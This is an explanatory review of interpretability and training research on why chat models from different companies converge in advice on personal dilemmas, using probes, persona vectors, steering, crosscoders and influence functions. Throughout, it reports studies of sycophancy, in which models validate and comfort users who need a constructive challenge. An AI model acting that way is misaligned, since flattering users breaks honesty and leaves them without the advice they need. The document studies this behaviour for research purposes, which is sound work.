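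The corrected results compare language models with image models, and two chat models trained on similar text may well be more alike. For advice, the weaker claim would mean that both chat models represent the job-offer message as similar to other messages about ageing parents and moving away. Even that may not hold for finer distinctions, since van Nuenen's four small models seldom agreed on what kind of problem a relationship post described.

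### Why the same representation can lead to different advice

CKA can equal 1 for two models that never give the same verdict. Suppose each model represents a dilemma by a single number, and recommends "leave" if the number is positive and "stay" if it is negative. One model represents four dilemmas as 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the other represents them as −1, −1, 1 and 1. Multiplying the numbers for any two dilemmas gives the same result in both models, so the tables of products that CKA compares are identical. Both models sort the dilemmas into the same two groups but recommend opposite options for each group.

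Real models are less likely to be exact opposites than to weigh the same considerations differently. Suppose two models both represent the job offer as a career gain of 6 and a need for care of 5, and each computes

score = gain − w × need,

with a positive score meaning "leave". If w is 1 in one model, its score is 1 and it recommends leaving. If w is 1.5 in the other, its score is −1.5 and it recommends staying. Now suppose the job is only slightly better and the mother needs constant help, with a gain of 1 and a need of 9. The scores are −8 and −12.5, so both models recommend staying. Shared representations would therefore produce agreement on easy questions, but on a real dilemma a modest difference in weighting is enough to reverse the advice. Actual networks do not compute anything this simple, but the pattern is the one in the studies of verdicts, where leading models agreed on most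 short moral questions and much less on contested quarrels.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested whether models with similar representations also give the same answers. It used 16 models from eight families, with up to 72 billion weights, and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Among pairs of the 14 smaller models, the average similarity of representations, measured by CKA, was 0.906 on problems the two models answered alike and 0.951 on problems they answered differently. This is the opposite of what one would expect if similar representations produced similar answers.

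They also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to have encoded the problems in similar ways and then processed them differently to reach an answer.

Some of these scores are probably inflated. They are raw CKA values, and the groups contained different numbers of problems, so group size could partly explain the small gap between 0.906 and 0.951. The contrast between earlier and later layers is much larger and appeared in nearly every pair of models. Usama and Chang also found that untrained models, with random weights, were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Models can therefore score high because they share a design, even if they have learned nothing in common.

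Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on mathematics problems that most of them solved than on those that most of them failed. The other subjects showed the reverse, though the difference was negligible for common sense. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. A personal dilemma has no correct answer and many reasonable ways to think about it, so if this explanation is right, dilemmas are unlikely to produce this kind of convergence.

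### Do models come to prefer the same things?

Similar preferences would be a more direct cause of similar advice than similar representations. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model tends to prefer it. With an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, the probability of choosing x over y is

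P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

More capable models made more consistent choices. The largest ones almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another's, even when different companies had made them. Probes could predict the utilities from activations, and did so more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining text causes the convergence, but they did not test this by changing the text.

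Part of the trend could come from small models choosing erratically. Random errors hide similarity, and the usual correction in statistics is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ measure how reliable the two sets of answers are. If two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.8, the observed figure is 0.4 when both reliabilities are 0.5, and 0.76 when both are 0.95. Larger models could look more alike mainly because their answers contain less noise.

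Many of the outcomes are also easy to rank. Almost anyone would put saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. It is therefore unsurprising that the overall ranking hardly changed when *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method with five models and 50 outcomes, but placed the choices inside different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The average correlation between tasks was 0.96.

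The finer rankings were less stable. About 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, with the most movement in comparisons of animals and of human lives. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied, and for the typical pair the highest rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. Rewording the question without changing the task had a much smaller effect in the team's related test on ranking countries.

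That test also gave some support to the idea of shared structure. On subjective questions, such as which country has better vibes, all five models moved towards countries in the Global South when writing a video script, and towards the Global North when asked the question on its own. Trhlik and colleagues think different tasks draw on different values learned in pretraining. If so, a private request for advice may bring out similar values in many companies' models, and the same models might lean another way when writing a magazine column about the same family.

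Preferences measured this way may not influence everything a model writes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated the utilities of seven newer models, then gave them writing tasks in a pretend competition. For example, they told a model that if its essay won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the essays and other texts written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers urged the models to do well, the corresponding figure was 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work.

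A model could still favour an outcome in its advice without working harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations. Choosing between charities resembles the method's comparisons of outcomes. Advice about the job offer is harder to predict from a general ranking, because the choice is between a good career and time with an ailing mother, and both rank high.

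## What have measurements inside models shown about advice?

Before one small chat model replies to a dilemma, its activations contain information about whether the person needs comfort, challenge or practical help, but its replies mostly comfort people. Researchers can make such a model challenge or reassure people more by changing its activations, and they have found similar mechanisms for moral judgement in several model families. These results don't yet explain why different companies' models agree, because the most detailed experiments on advice cover only one or two models each.

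### Training a probe on dilemmas

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a probe could use the activations of Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight chat model to predict which approach suited a dilemma. They gave the model 1,652 requests for advice and recorded activations about halfway through its layers at the last token of each prompt, after the model had processed the whole message but before it wrote a reply.

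To train the probe, the researchers also needed a correct answer for each dilemma. They used the approach of a human reply, as classified by Gemma, but counted Enabler replies as Healer and Doomer replies as Stoic. They assumed that even a harsh reply indicates that the person needed to be challenged, though in a better way. This gave 780 dilemmas labelled Healer, 692 Stoic and 180 Technician.

Let h be the activations for one dilemma, which the researchers compressed to 128 numbers. For each approach c, the probe has a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c, and it estimates the probability

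P(c | h) = e^(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ_k e^(w_k · h + b_k),

where the sum runs over the three approaches. Training adjusts the probe's weights to give the labelled approach a high probability, and leaves the chat model itself unchanged. The researchers trained the probe on four fifths of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest, then repeated this until they had tested it on every dilemma.

They scored the probe by balanced accuracy, the share it got right for each approach, averaged over the three. A probe that always answered "Healer" would be right for 47% of the dilemmas, but its balanced accuracy would be only 33%. They scored the model's own replies in the same way:

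| Approach that suited the dilemma | Probe was right | Reply took this approach |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | 64% | 32% |
| Stoic | 75% | 5% |
| Technician | 57% | 56% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.4% | 30.8% |

Of every 20 dilemmas that called for a challenge, a probe of the model's activations identified 15, while the model constructively challenged the person in one. The activations therefore differ depending on whether the person needs a challenge or comfort, but the replies hardly reflect this.

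The overall gap is somewhat inflated because the probe chose among three approaches, while a reply could fall into any of five. A comforting reply that Gemma classed as Enabler therefore counted as a miss even when the person needed comfort. This matters less for the Stoic dilemmas, because the model rarely challenged anyone.

A similar gap appeared when the standard was a judge's decision instead of human replies. The judge read only the post and decided whether good advice would have to question the writer's account. A second probe was used to distinguish the 642 posts where such questioning was central from the 605 where it was unnecessary. Given one post of each kind, the probe scored the one that called for questioning higher about 89% of the time. But when a post warranted a challenge and the probe flagged it, the model challenged the writer only 19% of the time.

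The model may also have trouble writing constructive challenges. Kumar and colleagues sampled six replies to each dilemma. Among the dilemmas that called for a constructive challenge, only 7.9% had at least one reply that offered it. Giving the model guidance on the right approach, drawn from the human reply, raised the figure only to between 21.7% and 23.1% in a smaller comparison.

### What the probe may be picking up

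Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that doesn't depend on the surrounding words. Kumar and colleagues trained another probe on the average of these embeddings, and its balanced accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. About five sixths of the original probe's advantage over guessing was therefore available from the words alone, without their order or context.

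The probe may therefore rely largely on the topic. A post that contains "AITA", short for "Am I the Asshole", probably comes from a forum where readers often challenge the writer. It is harder to tell from individual words whether the person with the job offer is facing or avoiding the decision about their mother, since "ill" and "salary" would appear in either message.

According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), a probe can score well by memorising words, so researchers also train it on random labels assigned to words. If the probe learns the random labels easily, its success on the real labels is less informative. Kumar and colleagues did not run this common check.

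*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, points out that some of the information a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives an example with a probe for true and false statements. The internal features that lined up most closely with the probe's weights were often not the ones that controlled the model's answers. Features selected by both alignment and activity changed the answers nearly three times as often as features selected by alignment alone.

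A simple example shows how the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose two of a model's activations are

a = s + n and b = n,

where s is 1 if the person needs a challenge and −1 if they need comfort, and n depends only on how rambling the message is. On average, the two kinds of dilemma differ only in a. But a − b equals s exactly, so the best probe subtracts b to remove the irrelevant variation. If researchers then steered along the probe's direction, they would raise a and lower b, and so also change the information about how rambling the message is.

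In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions between these two extremes in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for a probe was never the best one for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between averages.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a widely used way of finding such differences for character traits, and called the resulting directions persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. To find a direction for sycophancy, researchers have the model answer the same questions under two sets of instructions, one to show the trait and one to show its opposite. A judge then scores the answers, and the researchers discard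 any that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of remaining answers.

To steer the model, they change the activations h at one layer while it writes:

h ← h + c μ v / |v|,

where μ is the typical size of the activations at that layer. With c at 0.1, the change is a tenth of that size. A negative c pushes the model away from the trait.

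Moskvoretskii and colleagues used this method on versions of Olmo 3 saved during pretraining. They could extract working directions for some traits after 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early versions still steered the finished chat model. SFT reduced impoliteness, but sycophancy fell only with preference tuning. Results were broadly similar in Apertus, a model with different training data. Pretraining therefore seems to supply the traits, and post-training changes how strongly the model shows them.

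### Steering a model to challenge people

If the model comforts people because it is too sycophantic, steering it away from sycophancy should make it challenge them more. Kumar and colleagues found that this steering only slightly raised the share of replies that challenged the person when this was warranted, from 16% to 20%.

They then built a direction for constructive challenge from the difference between replies that challenged the person without contempt and replies that did not challenge them. At three increasing strengths, it raised the share to 23%, 28% and 39%. Unwarranted challenges rose from 1% to 5% at the highest strength.

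A model can flatter people less without challenging them more. For example, it can stop praising someone as a devoted child and still not ask whether they have talked to their mother about the job. In the researchers' data, a reply's position along the sycophancy direction predicted whether the reply challenged the person only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.57 on a measure where chance is 0.5. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also found that sycophancy fell into two clusters, and that probes trained on one worked poorly on the other.

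Half of the test dilemmas behind the 39% had also been used to build the direction, but the figures were similar on the other half, at about 38% for warranted challenges and 7% for unwarranted ones. The replies used to build the direction included some from models that the researchers had already trained to give more varied advice, so the original model's own replies might not have been enough to find it. The researchers also did not match the strength of the two kinds of steering, so stronger steering with the sycophancy direction might have had a larger effect.

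Steering did not reliably improve the advice either. At the highest strength, the challenge direction raised the average rating for tone, understanding and honesty from 4.40 to 4.54 out of 7, but this average does not include harm. The model trained to imitate human replies often issued challenges that were merely harsh, and the researchers tried to correct this by steering it from Doomer towards Stoic. Its share of Stoic replies instead fell from 13% to 10%, and its rating fell from 2.91 to 2.52.

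A direction may not control what its name suggests. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one direction for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarian ethics, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They tested both directions on three models, including Olmo's. Asking a model in words to reason as a Kantian made its answers more Kantian and less utilitarian, but the two directions had almost the same effect as each other and sometimes produced identical replies. Each direction mostly contained a general request to apply some ethical theory. Directions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had different effects, so the method can separate some opposites.

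### What models assume about the person

A model might comfort people because it treats their messages as requests for reassurance. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* by asking models to describe the person behind a message. For posts about personal conflicts and requests for advice, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in more than a quarter of their descriptions of people posting on "Am I the Asshole".

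The researchers also had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as whether the user wanted emotional support, wanted information or was in the right. The higher a model scored a message for wanting emotional support, the more its reply tended to validate the user, with an average correlation of 0.62.

They then trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models as they read the message. The probes for emotional support worked best, explaining 91% of the variation in scores for the larger model and 77% for the smaller one. Some of the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini, so Llama's activations could predict the scores another company's model would give the user. This suggests the models interpret such messages similarly. It also means a successful probe may be detecting a feature of the message, such as distressed wording, that any capable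 reader would notice.

Steering gave stronger evidence that these directions affect advice. When Cheng and colleagues steered the Llama models towards the assumption that the user wanted emotional support, the models' replies became more validating. Steering towards the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made the replies less validating. An automatic measure of reply quality fell by about 10% at most, compared with more than 50% when steering with probes trained on sycophancy itself.

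Steering towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the replies more indirect, which was the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues expected. This is perhaps because objective-sounding replies avoid giving an opinion. Someone who asks for an objective view of the job offer might therefore get a more evasive answer. The researchers caution that their directions may capture related features of language, and that they have not identified a single internal state that amounts to an assumption about the user.

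They suggest that models learn these assumptions from conversations between people. In a survey about 50 "Am I the Asshole" posts, one group judged what the writer wanted from other people and chose emotional support or reassurance 68% of the time. Another group imagined asking an AI system the question themselves and chose one of these 54% of the time. The different wording of the two questions may explain part of the gap, but participants also expected more information from AI in a second task with more similar wording.

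Training can change which of a model's assumptions about a user predict its reply. *Social Priors* (2026) compared a model with versions retrained on different descriptions of AI users. In the version trained on antisocial descriptions, the assumption that the user wanted emotional support no longer predicted a validating reply (correlation −0.02). The assumption that the user was right predicted it instead (0.35). Two companies' models could therefore validate the same person because of different assumptions.

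### Moral judgement in several model families

Research on moral judgement covers more models but uses much simpler material than personal dilemmas. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, using pairs of phrases such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child". They looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words. They copied the output of one head from the comforting version into the mocking version, and measured how much more favourably the model then judged mocking the child. They repeated this for every head and picked the ten in each model with the clearest effect on moral verdicts.

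All 14 models used these heads to judge things as good or bad in general, not only morally. The heads accounted for just as much of the effect when the models judged whether something was rude, unwise, badly made or poorly reasoned. On 400 everyday scenarios from the ETHICS collection, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between a model's verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

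Giving advice often means choosing between options, and the results for such choices were less uniform. When Liga and colleagues had the models choose between two labelled options, removing these heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. Some models may therefore use different components to choose between "leave" and "stay" than to call an act wrong.

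The study also gives a clear example of information that a probe can read but the model barely uses. From the output of the ten heads, a probe could tell which standard a phrase involved, such as morality or etiquette, 83% of the time, but it did equally well with ten random heads. The original ten heads treated the standards alike, and removing or altering the direction for moral words, which the researchers did in eight models, usually weakened moral verdicts by only a few per cent.

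*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found directions for the values of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models from several families. Steering along them changed answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and value. But the size of the effect can differ greatly between models, and post-training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to this steering while making the Llama and Mistral models more responsive.

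Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether models arrange values as people do. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which places 20 values in a circle with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones opposite. In a Qwen base model, the similarities between the directions representing the 20 values correlated with the theory at up to 0.51, falling to 0.33 in the chat version. Directions found by some other methods steered the model about as well but showed almost no such arrangement. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a model organises values as people do, and even a perfect match with the theory would not determine whether the model put the mother's care or the person's career first.

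### From one model to many

Most of the agreement that needs explaining is between GPT, Claude and Gemini models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. Kumar and colleagues' probes and steering all used versions of one small Olmo model, and Cheng and colleagues steered two Llama models. A mechanism that makes Olmo comfort a person with a dilemma may be missing from GPT, even if GPT writes a very similar reply. Olmo also learned partly from GPT-4.1's replies, and a model can copy another model's style without copying its internal mechanisms.

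Some directions in a model's activations carry over to other models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of two models on neutral text, then used it to move probes for truthfulness and sentiment from one to the other. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. Steering directions usually kept less of their effect, although most individual comparisons were inconclusive. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reports transferring a direction for sycophancy between two models with different designs, both of which then produced excessive flattery.

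A shared direction would show that two models can both become more sycophantic, but not why they are equally sycophantic by default. Models can also contain about the same information on which approach suits a dilemma and yet treat people quite differently. Kumar and colleagues compared the original Olmo chat model with seven versions that they had trained further in different ways. Across these eight models, the probe's balanced accuracy stayed between 62% and 68%, while that of the replies ranged from 23% to 45%. Finding this information in GPT and Claude with probes would therefore not explain why both models so often comfort people who need a challenge.

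## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations predict much the same behaviour from finished chat models, so comparing more of those models will not tell the explanations apart. Researchers can learn more by changing a model's training data or its activations and checking whether the advice changes.

| Test | Shared pretraining text | Tuning examples, ratings and rules | Shared assistant character | Shared internal structure |
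|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among base models | Already present | Weak | Weak until the prompt calls for a helpful adviser | Present, and stronger in more capable models |
| Change at each training stage | Existing leans get stronger | New leans appear when the relevant data do | Large early change, even without examples of advice | Little change |
| Change with prompt language | Advice follows what people write in each language | Small | Small | Small |
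| Removing documents | Removing human advice matters most | Removing tuning examples matters most | Removing portrayals of counsellors and assistants matters most | No single group of documents matters much |
| Same internal features cause the answer in different models | Possible, but not required | Possible, but not required | Yes, features of the character | Yes, features of the situation |

Won and Hu found a 5-point shift when the prompt language changed, which rules out very little because three of the four explanations fit a small change. Agreement among base models is more informative but harder to measure. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, point out that a base model needs special prompts to give coherent answers, which could themselves change the answers. With some of these prompts, their base models kept giving the same few answers, much as chat models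 do.

Fortier and colleagues also tested what SFT can add. They trained a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics, then added one metaphor for each of five topics, such as time and hope. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already tended to use, the trained model used it in 48% to 92% of its answers. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect. They conclude that SFT can amplify a shared habit but not introduce one. That is too strong, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor about time, less than 1% of the examples, were enough to teach it. A few dozen replies that all recommend "leave" might likewise create a lean that the base model never had.

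### Tracing advice back to documents

An influence function estimates how a model's reply would change if its developers had left out one training document and trained the model again. For a training set of n documents,

change in penalty ≈ (1/n) g(reply)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document).

The penalty is the one used in pretraining, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient g is how much the penalty for a text changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average penalty across the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. In an invented model with one weight, 1,000 training documents, gradients of −2 and −1, and an H of 4, removing the document would raise the penalty for the reply by 0.0005, which means the document made the reply slightly more likely.

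For the job offer, researchers could calculate a document's influence on a reply that recommends "leave" and subtract its influence on a matching reply that recommends "stay". The subtraction would largely cancel the influence of documents that merely mention salaries or illness.

The formula assumes that training has reached an exact minimum of the penalty, which rarely happens. Calculating H for a large model is also impractical, so researchers use approximations. And removing one document is the wrong test for a widespread opinion. If ten thousand advice columns favour leaving, removing any one of them will make almost no difference to the model's advice.

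In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether influence functions find the right documents. They removed every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, from a training set, and trained small models on the full and reduced sets. For cases that only the model trained on the full set got right, they looked at the ten sentences that the influence function ranked highest.

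Up to 86% of the top ten sentences for one grammatical pattern contained that pattern. For pronouns such as "himself", the figure was only 30%, while a simple search for matching words scored 100%. For facts, the figure was 35% at best. For a question about the capital of France, for example, most of the top sentences mentioned Paris or France but not both. Some of these indirect matches may have helped the model, so the low scores may not all be errors. But a view about when to leave home is spread more thinly through the training text than the name of a capital, so it would probably be harder to trace.

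One improvement is to trace a trait instead of a particular reply. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the gradient of the reply with the gradient of a direction in the activations, so the method looks for documents that strengthen a trait such as sycophancy. The researchers tested it on fine-tuning sets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model substantially reduced the unwanted trait. A simpler version, which only measures how well each example's activations line up with the direction, was about 20 times faster and often worked nearly as well. With a direction for comfort, researchers could use either version to search Olmo's post-training data for the examples that made it so reassuring.

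Retraining is essential to the test because influence scores can be a poor guide to what a change in the data will do. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed the documents or changed their weight. It also tests rewriting the influential replies instead of deleting them. Rewriting is useful for studying advice because it can change "leave" to "stay" while keeping the topic and the amount of text the same.

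OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds every stretch of a reply that appears word for word in the model's training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the longest and rarest stretches and shows up to ten documents for each. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds because the developers have sorted the whole text in advance, like the index of a book.

If Olmo's reply to the person with the job offer included the phrase "guilt is not a good compass", OLMoTrace could find pages with the same phrase. Liu and colleagues warn that such a page did not necessarily cause the reply. The model might have learned the phrase elsewhere, or learned to recommend leaving from pages that share no wording with its answer.

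*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to an Olmo model's answers to moral questions. For three sets of questions, from English, Chinese and multilingual sources, 67% to 75% of the top-ranked documents came from the same collection of web pages. But when the model answered in different languages, the matches came from different parts of the training data. This fits the idea that people who ask in Korean and in English get advice from different sources, but the tool matches words, so it would find documents in the language of the answer anyway.

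### Comparing a model before and after tuning

If post-training creates the reassuring manner, something inside the model should change when it becomes a chat model. Researchers can look for the change with a crosscoder, a small network trained on the activations of two models as they read the same text. It breaks both sets of activations down into one list of features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept:

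base activations ≈ Σ fᵢ bᵢ and chat activations ≈ Σ fᵢ cᵢ.

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is in the text, and bᵢ and cᵢ are its directions in the base and chat models. Training reduces the sum of the errors in both approximations and a penalty, λ Σ fᵢ(|bᵢ| + |cᵢ|), which keeps the list of active features short. If bᵢ shrinks to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) and used it to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Of 1 million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 seemed to belong only to the chat model, and a similar number only to the base model. Most of these had no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand did not, perhaps because the chat model used an old concept in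 a new way.

Many features that look new are not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which the penalty creates false ones. The penalty can erase a feature that is weak in the base model. Suppose a feature has activity 1 and true strength s, and the crosscoder gives it a direction of length b. The cost is

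(s − b)² + λb,

which is lowest at b = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a comfort feature with strength 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.8. The same feature with strength 0.15 in the base model gets a length of 0, so post-training seems to have invented something that it only strengthened.

The crosscoder can also split one shared feature into a "base" copy and a "chat" copy, because the two copies together incur the same penalty as one shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

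To detect both errors, they measured how much a "chat-only" feature helped reconstruct the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from a standard crosscoder on Google's Gemma 2 2B failed this test. A different design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising length, largely solved the problem. Its chat-only features responded to things like false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

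Even the improved crosscoder cannot show whether post-training created a feature or changed when an existing one becomes active. This is a serious limitation here, because a model could become more reassuring just because an existing comfort feature becomes active on more messages.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to mix unrelated concepts. Reserving some features for what the models had in common made the exclusive ones easier to interpret. In a later test on ten models, each trained to have a known behaviour, this version found the behaviour in six, while the method introduced in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found it in all ten.

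### Looking for the same features in different families

Comparing models from different companies is harder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compared Llama with Qwen using a crosscoder with separate sections for features the models share and features specific to each. It found a feature for American exceptionalism only in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. Steering with either feature changed the political content of replies from the model that had it, but had almost no effect on the other model.

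Most of the features that the method labelled exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied when the researchers retrained the crosscoder. They found the Chinese Communist Party feature in all five runs, but the American one in only four.

A study of advice would need the features that the crosscoder labels as shared, and those labels can be unreliable too. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports many "shared" features whose directions in the two models had almost nothing in common. The labels may still be right, because separately trained models can represent the same concept in different directions. A better check would be to strengthen a shared feature in each model and see whether both start comforting the person with the job offer. Even if they did, the crosscoder could not show whether the feature came from shared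 text, similar ratings or distillation.

### Copying activations to test a cause

Activation patching tests whether a particular internal state affects a model's answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some of a model's activations with ones saved from another run. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers then run the Colosseum sentence again, but replace the activations at one layer and position with those from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the model now answers "Paris", those activations were enough to change the answer.

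For the job offer, the two messages could differ only in whether the mother can manage alone. Suppose that the model's score for "leave" minus its score for "stay" is +2 when she can and −1 when she can't. These scores, called logits, are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. If copying one set of activations from the first run into the second raises the difference from −1 to +1.4, the patch has closed

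(1.4 − (−1)) / (2 − (−1)) = 0.8

of the gap. The numbers are invented, but they would suggest that the copied activations carry most of what the model uses about the mother's condition.

If the model chooses between options A and B, the patch may transfer the letter instead of the advice. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) deals with this by changing the option labels and their content in separate tests. A patch that transfers the advice to leave should still shift the model's answer towards leaving when that option moves from A to B.

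A negative result can also mislead, because the advice might stay the same even if the suppressed component normally influences it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found that suppressing one component of a model can recruit others, in base models as well as chat models. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains that these methods set a component to a value it would not naturally take for that message, so a strong effect may show what the component can do rather than what it usually does.

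Patching a model before and after post-training is more relevant to the explanations. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how strongly individual attention heads in Llama 3.1 carried a user's stated opinion into the answer. The ten strongest early heads in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Post-training apparently strengthened an existing mechanism. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the increase, because some of these heads will have ranked high in the chat model partly by chance.

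Researchers can also join parts of two models. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) combined the early layers of a base model or its chat version with the late layers of either one. Switching to the chat model's late layers raised the measured score by 0.76 logits with the base model's early layers, but by 2.44 with the chat model's. The difference, 1.68, is an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the late layers depends on which early layers are used. The interaction was positive in all five pairs of models, so studying only the early or only the late layers would have missed much of what post-training did.

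### Swapping the tuning data

The nearest completed experiment is by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose usual tuning data had given them different reasoning biases. They trained each model on both sets of tuning data, three times per combination with different random settings. They measured 32 biases, such as a preference for keeping things as they are, by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias.

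| Average distance between models' biases | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 |

Models that shared a base were about 11% closer to each other than models that didn't, while models that shared tuning data were only about 4% closer. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned on either OLMo's tuning data or one other dataset. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining.

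The base model mattered more than the tuning data, but neither explained most of the variation. On a common measure of how clearly points divide into groups, where 1 is a perfect division, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as training text, so "pretraining" here covers all three. The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning may still have an effect.

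A related experiment comes closer to the choice between a career and a parent. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models, which score replies during preference tuning and are usually made by training a language model further on people's ratings. The models scored single words as answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

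The difference remained when the ratings and the training method were identical, and it was already present in the base models. Two companies could therefore collect the same ratings and still reward different advice. One-word answers are very different from advice about an ailing mother, but the result suggests that the base model can influence preference tuning through the judge as well as through the model being tuned.

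Both experiments explain why models differ, but they are less useful for explaining why models agree. Any lean that both base models share would appear in every combination of base model and tuning data. To find the source of a shared lean, researchers would have to create versions of the training data with and without that lean.

### A crossed experiment on the job offer

Researchers could begin with two versions of the same pretraining corpus. Both would contain the same messages from people torn between work and family, but the replies would favour the career 70% of the time in corpus 1 and 30% of the time in corpus 2. The researchers would also write two sets of example replies for SFT, equal in length and warmth, with 70% favouring the career in one set and 30% in the other. Training a model on each combination of corpus and reply set would produce four chat models. A small number of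 altered passages might be enough, since in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comments making up about half a percent of the text changed which values a model favoured.

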